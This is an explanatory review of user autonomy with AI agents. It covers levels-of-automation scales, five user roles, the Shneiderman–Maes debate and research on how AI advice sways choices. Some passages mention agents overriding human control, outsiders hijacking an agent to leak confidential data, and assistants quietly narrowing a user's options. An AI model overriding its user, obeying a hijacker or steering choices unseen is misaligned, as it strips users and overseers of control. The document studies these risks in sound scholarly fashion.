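# User autonomy and AI agents: how people and assistants divide decisions and control

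## User autonomy and agent autonomy

User autonomy is a person's ability to set their own goals and make their own decisions, in line with their values, when using technology. Protecting it has become more pressing with AI agents. These are programs built on an AI model that answer questions and also take actions with tools, such as sending email or running code. A user can take an agent's advice and do the work themselves, share the work with it, approve its actions one at a time, or hand over the whole task and look at the result later. Researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use computers, have described such arrangements for decades, and since 2025 they have applied this knowledge to agents that carry out long tasks.

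*User Autonomy* (Friedman and Nissenbaum, 1996), a paper from a workshop at CHI, the main HCI conference, gave an early definition of autonomy as the capability to act on one's own decisions, guided by one's own reasons, desires and goals. In its example, a colleague called Jim put video-conferencing equipment in his office and found after the first session that the camera and microphone had no off switches. He could not tell whether anyone was watching or listening. The equipment made no decisions for Jim, but it gave him no way to act on a decision to turn off the camera or microphone. He attached an index card to the camera that he could flip down over the lens, and sewed a small felt bag to muffle the microphone.

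A year later Friedman and Nissenbaum (1997), in *Software Agents and User Autonomy*, applied the idea to software that acts for people. Researchers at the time judged such software by competence, completeness, correctness, efficiency, reliability and trust, and Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted to add user autonomy. This matters because a program can competently and reliably do something its user does not want.

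### Autonomy, agency and capability

Confusingly, "autonomy" is also the usual word for a property of the agent itself. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers have designed it to operate without user involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. Agent autonomy in this sense concerns who takes part in the work, while user autonomy concerns whose goals and decisions the work follows, so an increase in one is not by definition a decrease in the other.

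Feng and colleagues also distinguish agency from autonomy. They define agency, for both people and software, as the capacity to form an intention to act and then carry it out. An AI agent's abilities depend largely on its tools, so a developer who gives it a web browser raises its agency. In their example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator has little agency because it cannot even open a web page. But if it runs continuously in the background of an application and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision, it has a great deal of autonomy. An agent that has many tools but regularly stops to ask its user for feedback has more agency and less autonomy than the calculator agent.

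An agent's capability, meaning how well it performs its tasks, is also distinct from its autonomy. Developers usually measure capability with benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A highly capable agent operates at low autonomy if its developer requires it to consult the user before every action, and a mediocre one can run alone on a simple, well-scoped job. Feng and colleagues conclude that autonomy is a design decision. Even when the model, tools and setting are fixed, the developer still has to choose whether the user will be an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They grant that capability influences autonomy. It would not be sensible to leave an agent unsupervised on work it usually gets wrong, but a more capable model does not by itself oblige anyone to supervise it less.

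### What HCI researchers have meant by autonomy

Researchers use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. In *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023) reviewed 32 years of HCI research to see how researchers used the two words about people. In May 2022 they searched abstracts and keywords from the CHI conference and five journals for "agency" and "autonomy", and found 207 papers. They excluded 46 that did not discuss human agency or autonomy. To build a coding scheme, the first author read 77 papers and labelled passages with 466 distinct codes, which the team condensed into seven categories. The first author then applied the scheme to all 161 remaining papers, and a colleague independently coded 13 of them as a check.

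Only 58 of the 161 papers explicitly defined autonomy or agency, and another 47 implied a definition through their usage. In 57, it was unclear why either concept mattered. Bennett and colleagues call the terms "umbrella" constructs because they cover things as different as the feeling of having caused a button press and the personhood of someone living with dementia. The papers often used the two words interchangeably, although autonomy comes from the Greek for self-government and agency from the Latin for doing or setting in motion.

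The papers use the vocabulary loosely, but the review found four aspects that distinguish one use from another. These aspects are mostly implicit in the papers. The counts below overlap because a paper could fall into several categories.

| Aspect | What the papers attended to | Papers (of 161) |
|---|---|---|
| Self-causality and identity | Carrying out a task | 122 |
| | Making the decisions | 99 |
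| | Outcomes that fit the person's values and goals | 41 |
| | Effects on the person's identity, values and goals | 24 |
| Experience and material control | What the person can in fact do or influence | 113 |
| | How free or in control the person feels | 79 |
| Time-scale | A few seconds or less | 13 |
| | Up to a few hours | 113 |
| | Days or longer | 77 |
| Independence and interdependence | Acting without relying on others | 50 |
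| | Relying on others, or acting as part of a group | 54 |

People who disagree about whether AI agents threaten autonomy may well mean different things by the word. Suppose an agent plans and books someone's holiday, and the holiday is just what they would have wanted. If autonomy means carrying out the task, they have given it up. If it means making the decisions, how much they have kept depends on how many the agent left to them. If it means getting an outcome that fits their values, they have lost none.

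People can also feel more in control than they are. Bennett and colleagues cite research on workers who were free to schedule their own tasks and make their own decisions, but whose freedom led to added stress, unaccounted labour and skipped toilet breaks. They warn that a designer or employer could use the feeling of autonomy as an excuse for giving people less actual choice.

Time-scale also matters because people sometimes accept restrictions over minutes or hours to gain control over their wider lives. Three papers in the review described such "paradoxes". Some people blocked their own access to digital distractions to pursue longer-term goals. In another case, people with mild cognitive impairment accepted blocks or vetoes on risky websites, which let them keep browsing the web independently.

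The review is a limited guide to AI agents because it stops in May 2022, before agents built on language models were in general use. One person also did nearly all of the coding. The research it covers has a more serious gap. Many of the papers link autonomy to well-being, but they take the link from other fields. None of the 161 papers compared people's well-being before and after using a technology, or followed it over the long term.

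### Autonomy without independence

These papers cite self-determination theory, an account of human motivation by the psychologists Richard Ryan and Edward Deci, more often than any other outside theory, in 17 cases. *Self-Determination Theory* (Ryan and Deci, 2022) describes autonomous action as action taken with a full sense of volition, endorsement and choice. Its opposite is controlled action, taken because of a promised reward, a feared punishment or some other pressure. Ryan and Deci count autonomy as one of three basic psychological needs, along with competence and relatedness (connection with other people).

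People can do a task autonomously without enjoying it. Ryan and Deci rank the motives for unenjoyable tasks by how far people have made them their own. Acting only to gain a reward or escape a penalty ranks lowest. Acting to avoid guilt or win approval ranks slightly higher because the pressure is internal. Accepting that the task is worthwhile ranks higher still, and it ranks highest when that acceptance fits with the person's other values. Someone who dislikes filing expenses but does it because they think honest accounts are important is therefore acting with considerable autonomy.

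Autonomy does not require acting alone. In *Facilitating Optimal Motivation and Psychological Well-Being Across Life's Domains*, Deci and Ryan (2008) define independence as functioning alone without relying on others, and they complain that some psychologists have confused it with autonomy. A man who insists on doing everything himself because he thinks he must look competent is independent, but he is acting under pressure. A woman who gladly relies on her partner is both dependent and autonomous. Bennett and colleagues found the same confusion in HCI papers, some of which used "autonomy" as a near synonym for "independence".

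By this reasoning, a person who lets an agent book their travel so they can spend the evening on something else has lost some independence but kept their autonomy. An employee who uses the same agent only because a manager counts how often they use it may have lost some of both. There is solid evidence that this kind of pressure can reduce people's interest in an activity. By 1999, more than 100 published experiments had tested what happens when people are rewarded for activities they already find interesting, and Deci and Ryan report that, taken together, the experiments showed a loss of interest. Other studies found that deadlines and surveillance also reduced interest, while choice increased it.

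This research mostly concerns parents, teachers, managers and partners, so extending it to software is still an inference. If autonomy is defined as a sense of volition, a system could also narrow a person's options without their noticing and without reducing their measured autonomy. A usable definition of user autonomy has to include the real ability to set goals and make decisions, as well as the sense of doing so.

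### Direct manipulation and software agents

People already disagreed in the 1990s about how far to rely on software in this way. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) presents a debate held at two conferences. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, argued for direct manipulation, a term he had coined in 1982 for interfaces in which the user selects visible objects by pointing, can reverse each action, and sees its effect at once. Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Laboratory, argued for software agents, by which she meant programs that learn a user's habits and interests, act without waiting for instructions, keep running while the user does something else, and adapt as the user's interests change.

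Shneiderman pictured the user as an independent person in command of a powerful instrument. He showed a display of 4,700 young offenders, plotted as dots by age and by how many days officials took to decide on a treatment plan. Odd lines of dots appeared, which his team at first took for a bug. Clicking on them showed that they were drug busts, with all the cases from one county, on one day, and on the same charge of narcotics possession. He found it hard to see how anyone could program an agent to anticipate all the patterns the eye picks up in a tenth of a second.

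Maes had in mind a busier and less expert user, who would do better to share the work with an agent. The Web was vast, unstructured and always changing, new computer buyers could not program their video recorders, and people had more and more to keep track of. She argued that people have to delegate once their workload passes a certain point. In Kasbah, a marketplace that her group was testing at MIT, an agent could haggle over the sale of a second-hand CD on a user's behalf. The user could tell it to ask $12 at first, go no lower than $9, find a buyer within two months and hold out on the price until near the deadline.

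Shneiderman most feared a loss of responsibility. He thought that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encouraged people to blame the computer for failures that programmers or operators had caused. He particularly disliked interfaces that pose as human characters because he thought they deceive users, make the system harder to predict and take away the feeling of having done the job oneself. The CHI 97 press release (1997) summarized his side's case that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment. Maes worried more that users would be overwhelmed by information while designers kept adding sliders and buttons. She accepted that delegation has drawbacks, since a person who leaves the car to a mechanic never learns to fix cars and does not know exactly what the mechanic does. But she would not want to repair her engine even if it had a perfect interface, and she preferred to learn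 about other things.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called agents a complement to direct manipulation. No agent can predict every film a person might like, she argued, so people still need a good interface for finding films themselves and must be able to bypass the agent. She said good design rested on understanding and control, and that "users must never feel out of control". Shneiderman remarked that he might have written her slide himself. He conceded "half a point" on software that adapts to its circumstances, much as a car engine adjusts to the temperature and fuel mixture while the driver just steps on the gas. He was content for this to happen out of users' sight, as long as they could still predict what the system would do.

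Some of this agreement was easier to reach because the stakes were low. Maes told a questioner that she worked on applications where an error does little harm, such as suggesting the wrong Web page, because she thought it would be very hard to build agents that are always right. Errors by an agent that sends email or runs code can do more harm. The debate also relied on demonstrations and analogies rather than measurements of people doing the same task both ways, and Shneiderman closed by pleading for studies of real users.

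### Giving up control over the details

The CD seller in Kasbah shows that an agent can have high autonomy without any loss to the user. The agent may bargain for two months on its own, but the owner decided to sell, set the price limits and deadline, and chose the bargaining style. More generally, Friedman (1998) explains in *User Autonomy*, her report on the CHI 96 workshop, that giving up control in one place can increase it overall, because pursuing a high-level goal can mean constraining lower-level desires. Standard interfaces, for instance, restrict what people can adjust but spare them from relearning every system. People want different trade-offs, though. A participant from the animation-software company SOFTIMAGE described users who would tolerate crashes for greater control, and others who would give up some control for reliability.

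Whether such a trade serves the user depends a good deal on what they can do and find out. According to Friedman, a system undermines autonomy when it lacks a capability the user needs, when it is too complex to use, when it does not show how it works, or when someone misrepresents what it does. Jim's missing off switch is an example of the first problem, and it involved no agent. Her example of hidden workings is a mail filter, which may sort messages very well without showing why it deleted some of them. The user then cannot judge whether its rules match their own priorities.

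Shneiderman came across a similar, smaller case after the CHI 97 debate. A colleague had taken photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most of them were blurred because the colleague didn't know that the camera focused on whatever was in the centre of the frame. Shneiderman took part of the blame for not explaining the camera, and put the rest on the colleague and on the manufacturer, whose design gave too little feedback.

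Users can still lose something when an agent works well and openly. Bennett and colleagues found several papers in which people who had a say in decisions but no part in carrying them out ended up with less agency. For people in supported living, doing everyday things for themselves helped sustain their sense of self. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about language learners, who need practice more than a finished translation. An agent may also change what its user wants, and a user who checks only whether it followed instructions will not notice the change.

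Delegation is compatible with a person's autonomy as long as the person can revise or withdraw it, and an agent that can override its user doesn't meet that condition. In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell and colleagues (2025) oppose building agents that can write and execute their own code beyond predefined constraints, because that freedom could allow an agent to override human control. They also warn of hijacking, in which a malicious outsider instructs an agent to pass on confidential information, then uses that information to damage the user's reputation or finances. They prefer semi-autonomous systems, but say the balance of risk and benefit still depends on the degree of autonomy, the complexity of the tasks and the nature of the human involvement.

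## Scales of autonomy, from ten levels of automation to five user roles

Since the 1970s, researchers have been ranking the many arrangements between doing a job by hand and leaving all of it to a machine. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank (1978) studied remotely operated underwater vehicles with mechanical arms. No robot of the time could do such work alone, but a computer could take over parts of it from the operator. Paul Fitts had already published a list in 1951 of what people do better (such as improvising and exercising judgment) and what machines do better (such as responding quickly and applying great force). In a later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that he and Verplank proposed levels of automation to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not.

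Their original table was three pages long. Most people know it from the ten-line version that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. The right-hand column below applies each level to an assistant handling a meeting invitation.

| Level | What the computer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The user reads the invitation and answers it |
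| 2 | Offers a full set of options | It lists every free slot in the user's calendar |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows three slots that would suit |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends Tuesday at ten |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | It accepts for Tuesday once the user clicks "yes" |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | It accepts in ten minutes unless the user stops it |
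| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | It accepts and sends the user a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It accepts, and the user finds out by asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It accepts, and reports only what it rates as important |
| 10 | Decides everything and ignores the person | It runs the calendar without regard to the user |

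The scale combines choice, permission and information in a single number, though a user may care a lot about one of these and very little about another. From level 2 to level 4, the user sees fewer options but still makes the choice. If the user does nothing, the assistant leaves the invitation unanswered at level 5 and accepts it at level 6. From level 7 to level 9, the assistant makes the decision, and the levels differ only in how much the user hears about it afterwards.

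### Grading four stages separately

A single number also doesn't show which part of a job the computer does. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. Each function gets its own grade, from fully manual to fully automatic.

An email assistant might collect messages from three accounts and remove the spam without being told to. It might also summarise long threads, pick out deadlines and rank everything by urgency. When a message needs an answer, it drafts two replies for the user to choose between, but cannot send either. This assistant is highly automated in gathering and analysing information, much less so in deciding, and entirely manual in acting. A single grade for its automation could reasonably be high or low, depending on whether the grader gave more weight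 to sorting or sending.

The separate grades also show where things can go wrong. The assistant cannot email the wrong person by itself, because the user presses "send". But that does not help if the spam filter hides an important message, because the user never gets to decide what to do with it. The same thing happens, less visibly, when the assistant ranks an important message fortieth.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted the model to help designers choose which functions to automate, and how far. They thought the choice mattered because automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it, and can add the work of coordinating with the machine. A designer first considers how automation would affect the person's mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next) and complacency, and whether it would cause any loss of skill.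 The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong action would be.

The grades depend on how finely the designer divides the system. As part of the email assistant, the spam filter belongs to information gathering. But taken by itself, the filter reads a message, classifies it, decides that it is junk and moves it out of sight, so it performs all four functions with hardly any human involvement.

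### Five roles for the user

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang instead define each level by the role the user plays, and they allow that the user may be another AI agent.

| User's role | Who plans | Control the user must have | Work it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The user | The agent acts only when the user calls on it or approves its suggestion | High-stakes work that needs expertise; learning a skill |
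| 2. Collaborator | Both | Control can pass either way, and both see the progress | Work the agent can't do reliably throughout, or that the user values doing |
| 3. Consultant | The agent, with the user's feedback | Ways to give detailed feedback, beyond yes or no | Long tasks that draw on the user's knowledge and preferences |
| 4. Approver | The agent | Approval of consequential actions, on conditions the user can set | Tasks with many low-stakes decisions |
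| 5. Observer | The agent | An emergency off-switch | Closed environments; work that a user's help would make worse |

To show that these are design choices, Feng and colleagues follow one request through all five roles. The user wants help understanding how generative AI has affected the US economy since ChatGPT's release in 2022. The agent always has the same model and tools, and it works on the user's computer, where it can browse the web, run code and write documents.

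As operator, the user decides to start with a web search, and the agent suggests search terms. It summarises a report when the user clicks a button and looks up literature on any concept the user highlights. When the user downloads some data and opens a code editor, the agent offers to complete lines of code there. It doesn't decide which data source is more trustworthy, because that is a matter of judgment and the user has not asked.

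When the user is a collaborator, the agent drafts a plan and the user edits it directly. The user delegates reading and summarising reports to the agent while working on the hypotheses and data analysis. When the agent finds an article behind a paywall, it tells the user, who decides to skip it. Both put their findings into a shared document, where the user can change what the agent wrote. If the agent gets stuck repeating a search or invents references, the user can take over its work.

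When the user is a consultant, the agent leads and the user influences it through comments. The user can pause the agent, request changes and have it repeat a step, but cannot edit its output freely. In the example, the user tells the agent they would rather review the research questions before considering quantitative analysis, and the agent removes that step from its plan. The agent also asks which areas to explore further and checks its references with the user.

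A user in the approver role hears from the agent much less than one in the consultant role. Before the work starts, the user can specify which actions need approval, such as anything involving a login screen. The agent then displays its plan without waiting for comments, chooses its own datasets and comes back to the user only when something blocks it, for instance when an analysis tool requires an access key. Before writing the report, it proposes a casual bullet-point document and offers other formats if the user refuses, whereas a consultant might have had to describe what they wanted.

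The observer sends the request and receives a finished report with code and charts. They can read a log of the agent's activity but cannot add information or redirect the agent. Small errors may compound over many steps, and Feng and colleagues think the risks of such agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They make an exception for simulations and other closed environments, and for material so complicated that a user would introduce mistakes.

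They also placed existing products on the scale, as of June 2025. The user was an operator in Microsoft Copilot, a consultant in Google's Gemini Deep Research, an approver in the coding agent Devin, and a collaborator in OpenAI's product called Operator.

People using an agent may not know which role they have. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, describe research by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure of theirs. Some misunderstood when they needed to take over, and some hesitated to give an instruction because they could not tell how far the agent would go with it.

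### Measuring how much help an agent needs

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation" that would let others check a developer's claim that an agent is, say, a level 3 system. A user stands by to help the agent with a set of test tasks. The evaluator first sets a threshold for success and runs the agent with no help. If it reaches the threshold on all the main tasks, it counts as level 5. Otherwise the user joins in as an approver, granting or refusing permission, and the agent tries again. In each further round the user does more, first giving feedback as a consultant and then sharing the work as a collaborator, and records what they did. The agent's level is the one with the least user involvement at which it reaches the threshold.

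If the threshold is 80 per cent, an agent that completes 60 per cent of the tasks alone, 72 per cent with approvals and 85 per cent with feedback is at level 3. A level 1 agent would need five rounds, so an evaluator can save money by starting at the level they expect and moving up or down. A developer could use the result to support an application for an "autonomy certificate", which would cap the level at which the agent may operate.

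The procedure is hard to reconcile with the claim that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. Lowering the threshold to 70 per cent, or using easier tasks, would move the agent in the example from level 3 to level 4 without any change to its design. A weak agent whose developer gave it no way to receive help would fail every round and end up with no level, although by design it belongs at level 5. The test therefore measures how much help an agent needs on particular tasks, which is useful to know before leaving it unsupervised, but it is a less direct guide to how much say the agent gives its user. Feng and colleagues also only sketched the procedure and did not try it on any agent.

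An evaluator could instead read the agent's code. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, Stein, Cihon and colleagues score the code that runs an AI system for its potential impact and for the oversight it allows, and demonstrate the method on applications of the AutoGen framework. Reading the code avoids the cost and danger of running the agent, but Feng and colleagues object that code doesn't capture how the agent and user interact.

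### Scales with other starting points

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, classify AI systems by performance, generality and autonomy. Their autonomy levels are named after the AI's role. The scale runs from 0, with no AI, through tool, consultant, collaborator and expert to fully autonomous agent, as described by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. More capable systems make the higher levels possible, but Morris and colleagues agree with Feng's group that capability does not determine which level to use. That choice depends on the context, including safety.

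In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) grade tasks by how much human involvement they call for. Their Human Agency Scale runs in the opposite direction from the other two, from H1 (the agent handles the task alone) to H5 (the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement). They stress that a higher level is not better. The three scales match roughly as follows:

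| Division of work | Morris and colleagues: role of the AI | Feng and colleagues: role of the user | Shao and colleagues: human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person directs | 1 Tool, 2 Consultant | 1 Operator | H5 Continuous, H4 Required for success |
| Both share the work | 3 Collaborator | 2 Collaborator | H3 Equal partnership |
| The AI leads, the person guides | 4 Expert | 3 Consultant | H2 Minimal |
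| The AI works, the person approves | No equivalent | 4 Approver | H2 Minimal |
| The AI works alone | 5 Agent | 5 Observer | H1 None |

The same label can mean different things on different scales. On one scale, a "consultant" is an AI that waits for a person to call on it; on another, it is a person whom the agent consults. "Level 5" can mean that a person does nothing or that they must stay involved throughout. When a company reports its product's level, readers need to know which scale it used to understand what the level means.

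Shao and colleagues used their scale in a survey of 1,500 workers in 104 occupations between January and May 2025. The survey covered 844 computer-based tasks. Workers rated tasks from their own jobs on how much they would like an AI system to do each one completely and how much collaboration it would need. A group of 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how capable agents were of doing the same tasks at the time.

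The average worker leaned towards automating 46.1 per cent of the tasks. The most common reason, given in 69 per cent of the favourable responses, was to free up time for high-value work. Workers in arts, design and media favoured automating only 17.1 per cent of tasks. One wanted help with the tedious parts of the workflow but added, "No content creation." Across all occupations, workers' wish to hand over a task correlated only weakly with the experts' view of whether an agent could do it (rank correlation 0.17, where 1 would be perfect agreement).

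Equal partnership was the most common level in 47 of the 104 occupations. Workers and experts chose the same level for 26.9 per cent of tasks. Workers chose more human involvement than experts considered necessary for 47.5 per cent of tasks, and less for the remaining quarter. Experts rated 16 occupations as mostly H1, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents. Editors were the only workers who mostly chose H5.

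Shao and colleagues present these levels as what workers desire, but the survey question was how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone could answer that a task needs a lot of human input and still wish it didn't. H3 is also the middle of a five-point scale, which people often choose when they are unsure. The ratings of workers' desire for automation are more reliable because that question was about what they wanted. The experts agreed with one another only moderately, and they were judging the agents of early 2025, which newer ones have since surpassed.

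### Do levels help designers?

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, argued about levels of automation long before AI agents. Critics complained that Sheridan and Verplank's scale gave designers no guidance on how to use it. In *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan replies that this was never the original report's purpose. In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* published a special issue on the debate, and EE World summarised it in *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*. David Kaber opened the issue by calling for more detailed levels that would describe how people respond to each one. Sheridan thought that making a science of dividing work between people and machines "may be an unachievable objective".

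Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, went further and suggested that the field might have to drop the idea of levels. They criticized a 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which pooled 18 experiments and found that as automation increased, people performed better and had less work in routine conditions, but knew less about what was going on and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. If it holds generally, a designer can use the level of automation to predict its effects on the operator.

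Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out that only four of the 18 studies had participants who were not students, and that those four showed little sign of the pattern. In one, which tested air traffic controllers, the level of automation made no significant difference on any of six measures. Jamieson and Skraaning argued that a complex plant differs in kind from a laboratory task that a student can learn in a few hours, so defining finer levels of automation would not make the predictions hold.

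They also had evidence from practice. A working group for the US Federal Aviation Administration found that several airlines had started with strict definitions of levels for their pilots and later dropped them. Pilots choose the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features independently, and the many possible combinations do not fall into a single order from low to high automation. At a 2014 workshop on automating oil drilling, a software architect from Schlumberger asked whether anyone in the audience found levels useful, and nobody said yes.

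In 2019, Jamieson and Skraaning published a study of nuclear control-room crews that they took as evidence against the lumberjack effect. Some of the researchers behind the pooled analysis objected. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues noted that a plant valve failed in the experiment, while the computer system guiding the crews kept working. The lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself fails. The experiment also did not measure routine performance and had only eight crews in each condition. It tested whether operators knew which readings were important, not whether they knew what the readings were. The operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack effect.

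These faults are serious, so the nuclear study cannot refute the effect. The 18 experiments cannot establish it for trained professionals either, and Wickens and colleagues call that question open. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommended levels of automation for the early phases, when designers are working out which tasks could go to the person and which to the machine. For testing and operation, he turned mostly to other methods, such as studying how people and a prototype depend on each other.

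The same seems roughly true of AI agents. Feng and colleagues describe five user roles but report no experiment on whether people do better in one than in another. The airlines' experience is also a warning against assigning a single level to a whole agent. An agent might read a user's email freely, ask before sending any, and have no permission to delete. Its user is then an observer when it reads, an approver when it sends, and an operator when something needs deleting, so a list of permissions describes the arrangement better than a single level does.

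### High automation with high human control

Every scale so far runs from human control to machine control, so more of one seems to mean less of the other. Ben Shneiderman, who argued for direct manipulation in his 1990s debate with Pattie Maes, objected to this in 2020. He proposed plotting automation and human control on separate axes. A piano gives its player a lot of control with almost no automation. An airbag is the reverse, because a crash leaves no time for a person to decide. A modern digital camera is high on both. It sets the focus and exposure and steadies the picture, while the photographer chooses the subject, the framing and the moment. Shneiderman wanted designers to aim for this combination more often.

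*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* takes nearly the opposite position: "The more autonomous the system, the more we cede human control." But Mitchell and colleagues define a higher level on their scale of agents as one with less input from the user and less code from the developer, so control falls by definition as the level rises.

Shneiderman's camera is high on both axes because the automation and the control apply to different decisions. Either the camera or the photographer sets the exposure, though a manual override lets the photographer take that decision back. An agent can offer the same combination if it handles details within goals and limits that its user has set, unless the user wanted to decide those details. The two axes are therefore most useful when a designer applies them to one decision at a time.

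*Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses a different pair of axes, the five user roles and five levels of agency, where agency means what the agent can perceive and affect. A model at the lowest level only works with the text it receives. The next levels add safe local tools, then reading outside sources, then making changes that are easy to reverse, and finally making payments or altering official records. Feng's group treats autonomy and agency as separate design choices, but Safin and Balta argue that a designer who raises one may have to lower the other, because an agent working alone has fewer people to catch its mistakes. An agent that scans new legislation all day and posts summaries can run unattended because it only reads its sources. One that updates a government database is acceptable if an official triggers each step. Their chart of acceptable combinations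 is a sketch rather than a measurement, but it accounts for the damage an agent could do, which the five roles leave out.

### An agent that never asks but can be interrupted

Suppose a coding agent runs on auto-approve, which lets it act without asking for permission, and it never asks its user any questions. The user can still watch it work, stop it, type a correction and have it resume.

None of the five roles quite fits this user. As with an observer, the agent makes all the decisions and asks for nothing, but an observer can only shut the agent off entirely, and this user can pause and redirect it. A consultant can do both, but a consultant's agent is supposed to seek advice. An approver's agent doesn't match either, because it returns to the user when something blocks it.

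Researchers who have borrowed the roles disagree about whether an observer can intervene. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for grading the risk of agents that companies build for themselves, the observer can only monitor. Safin and Balta write that the observer "monitors and can intervene". Two agents could therefore both count as level 5 although one accepts corrections and the other does not. The ten-level scale does not capture this difference, because it has a veto before the computer acts and several kinds of report afterwards, but no level for interrupting a task under way. An assisted evaluation would also miss it, because an agent that succeeds in the round without help is level 5 whether or not a user could have intervened.

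The difficulty is that each role combines how often the agent consults the user with what the user may do without being asked. A designer could describe these separately. The coding agent asks its user nothing but lets the user watch, pause and redirect it. Another agent might ask for approval ten times an hour and offer no way to stop it between requests.

How useful it is to interrupt an agent depends on whether the user notices a problem in time and on what the agent has already done. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorised it. A user who stops a coding agent halfway through a bad edit can restore a saved version of the files, but stopping an email agent just after it has written to a customer does not bring the message back.

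## When the assistant advises and the user decides

When an assistant only gives advice, the user makes every choice, a role Feng and colleagues call the operator. The assistant can still affect the user's autonomy, because it can influence a decision before the user makes it through the options it shows, their order, the default, what it recommends and when it recommends it.

### How advice shapes a choice

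Suppose someone asks an assistant to help them find a hotel, and it cuts hundreds of options down to a handful. The user can reject any of these but can't consider the hotels it left out. In RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), the policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux calls this kind of influence "agenda control". He studies groups that make decisions together, but one person choosing from a short list is in much the same position.

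The order of the list also affects what the user chooses. People tend to favour items near the top, and *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites eye-tracking and click-log studies of search results as evidence. Language models have a similar tendency, though its strength varies. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) measured how a hotel's place in a list of five affected its chances of being recommended. Across all the models, the fifth hotel's chances were 3.7 percentage points lower than the first's. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, first place added about 26 points. A booking site's listing order can therefore affect which hotels an assistant recommends, and the order of those recommendations can affect which one the user picks.

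A default is the option that stands if the user does nothing. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser called people's tendency to stay with an existing option "status quo bias". *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) adapted three of their problems, about budgets, investments and job offers, for a chatbot to pose. *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making* (2025) points out that even a random arrangement of options has some influence, so a designer cannot avoid these effects by refusing to arrange them. It adds that a chatbot's wording can reduce a bias as well as exploit it.

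Two biases affect how people respond to a recommendation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes automation bias as accepting a system's suggestions even when they are wrong. Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, so people agree with an AI system more often if they see its answer before forming their own. Unlike automation bias, which is an error by definition, anchoring can draw someone towards a right answer as well as a wrong one.

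Researchers can put a number on the pull of advice if they record a person's estimate before and after the advice arrives:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (AI's estimate − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20, sees the AI's estimate of 40 and settles on 30 has given the AI's advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave the AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and its influence grew under time pressure. Moving halfway towards a good adviser's estimate is often sensible, so this figure alone doesn't show that the experts relied on the AI too much.

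People can also hold on to their first view. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), 400 people chose a pension portfolio, received an AI recommendation and chose again. Each extra point of distance between a person's first choice and the recommendation was associated with about 0.93 extra points between their final choice and the recommendation, so most people hardly changed their choice. A written rationale made no detectable difference.

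In other experiments, people deferred to AI advice far more. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* describes people solving puzzles with a chatbot. Their accuracy fell to roughly 31 per cent when its advice was wrong, but having access to it made them more confident in their answers. People who reported more trust in technology deferred to the chatbot more often. People follow advice too readily in some settings and ignore it in others, so designers cannot simply aim for less reliance.

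### People, AI and the two together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured how well people and an AI system did separately and together. In more than 95 per cent of the combined systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, so the analysis is mostly about advice.

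Because the experiments scored tasks in different ways, Vaccaro and colleagues compared them using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI outperformed about 74 per cent of people without it. But the pairs did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). Judged only on performance, it would have been better on average to use just the stronger of the two.

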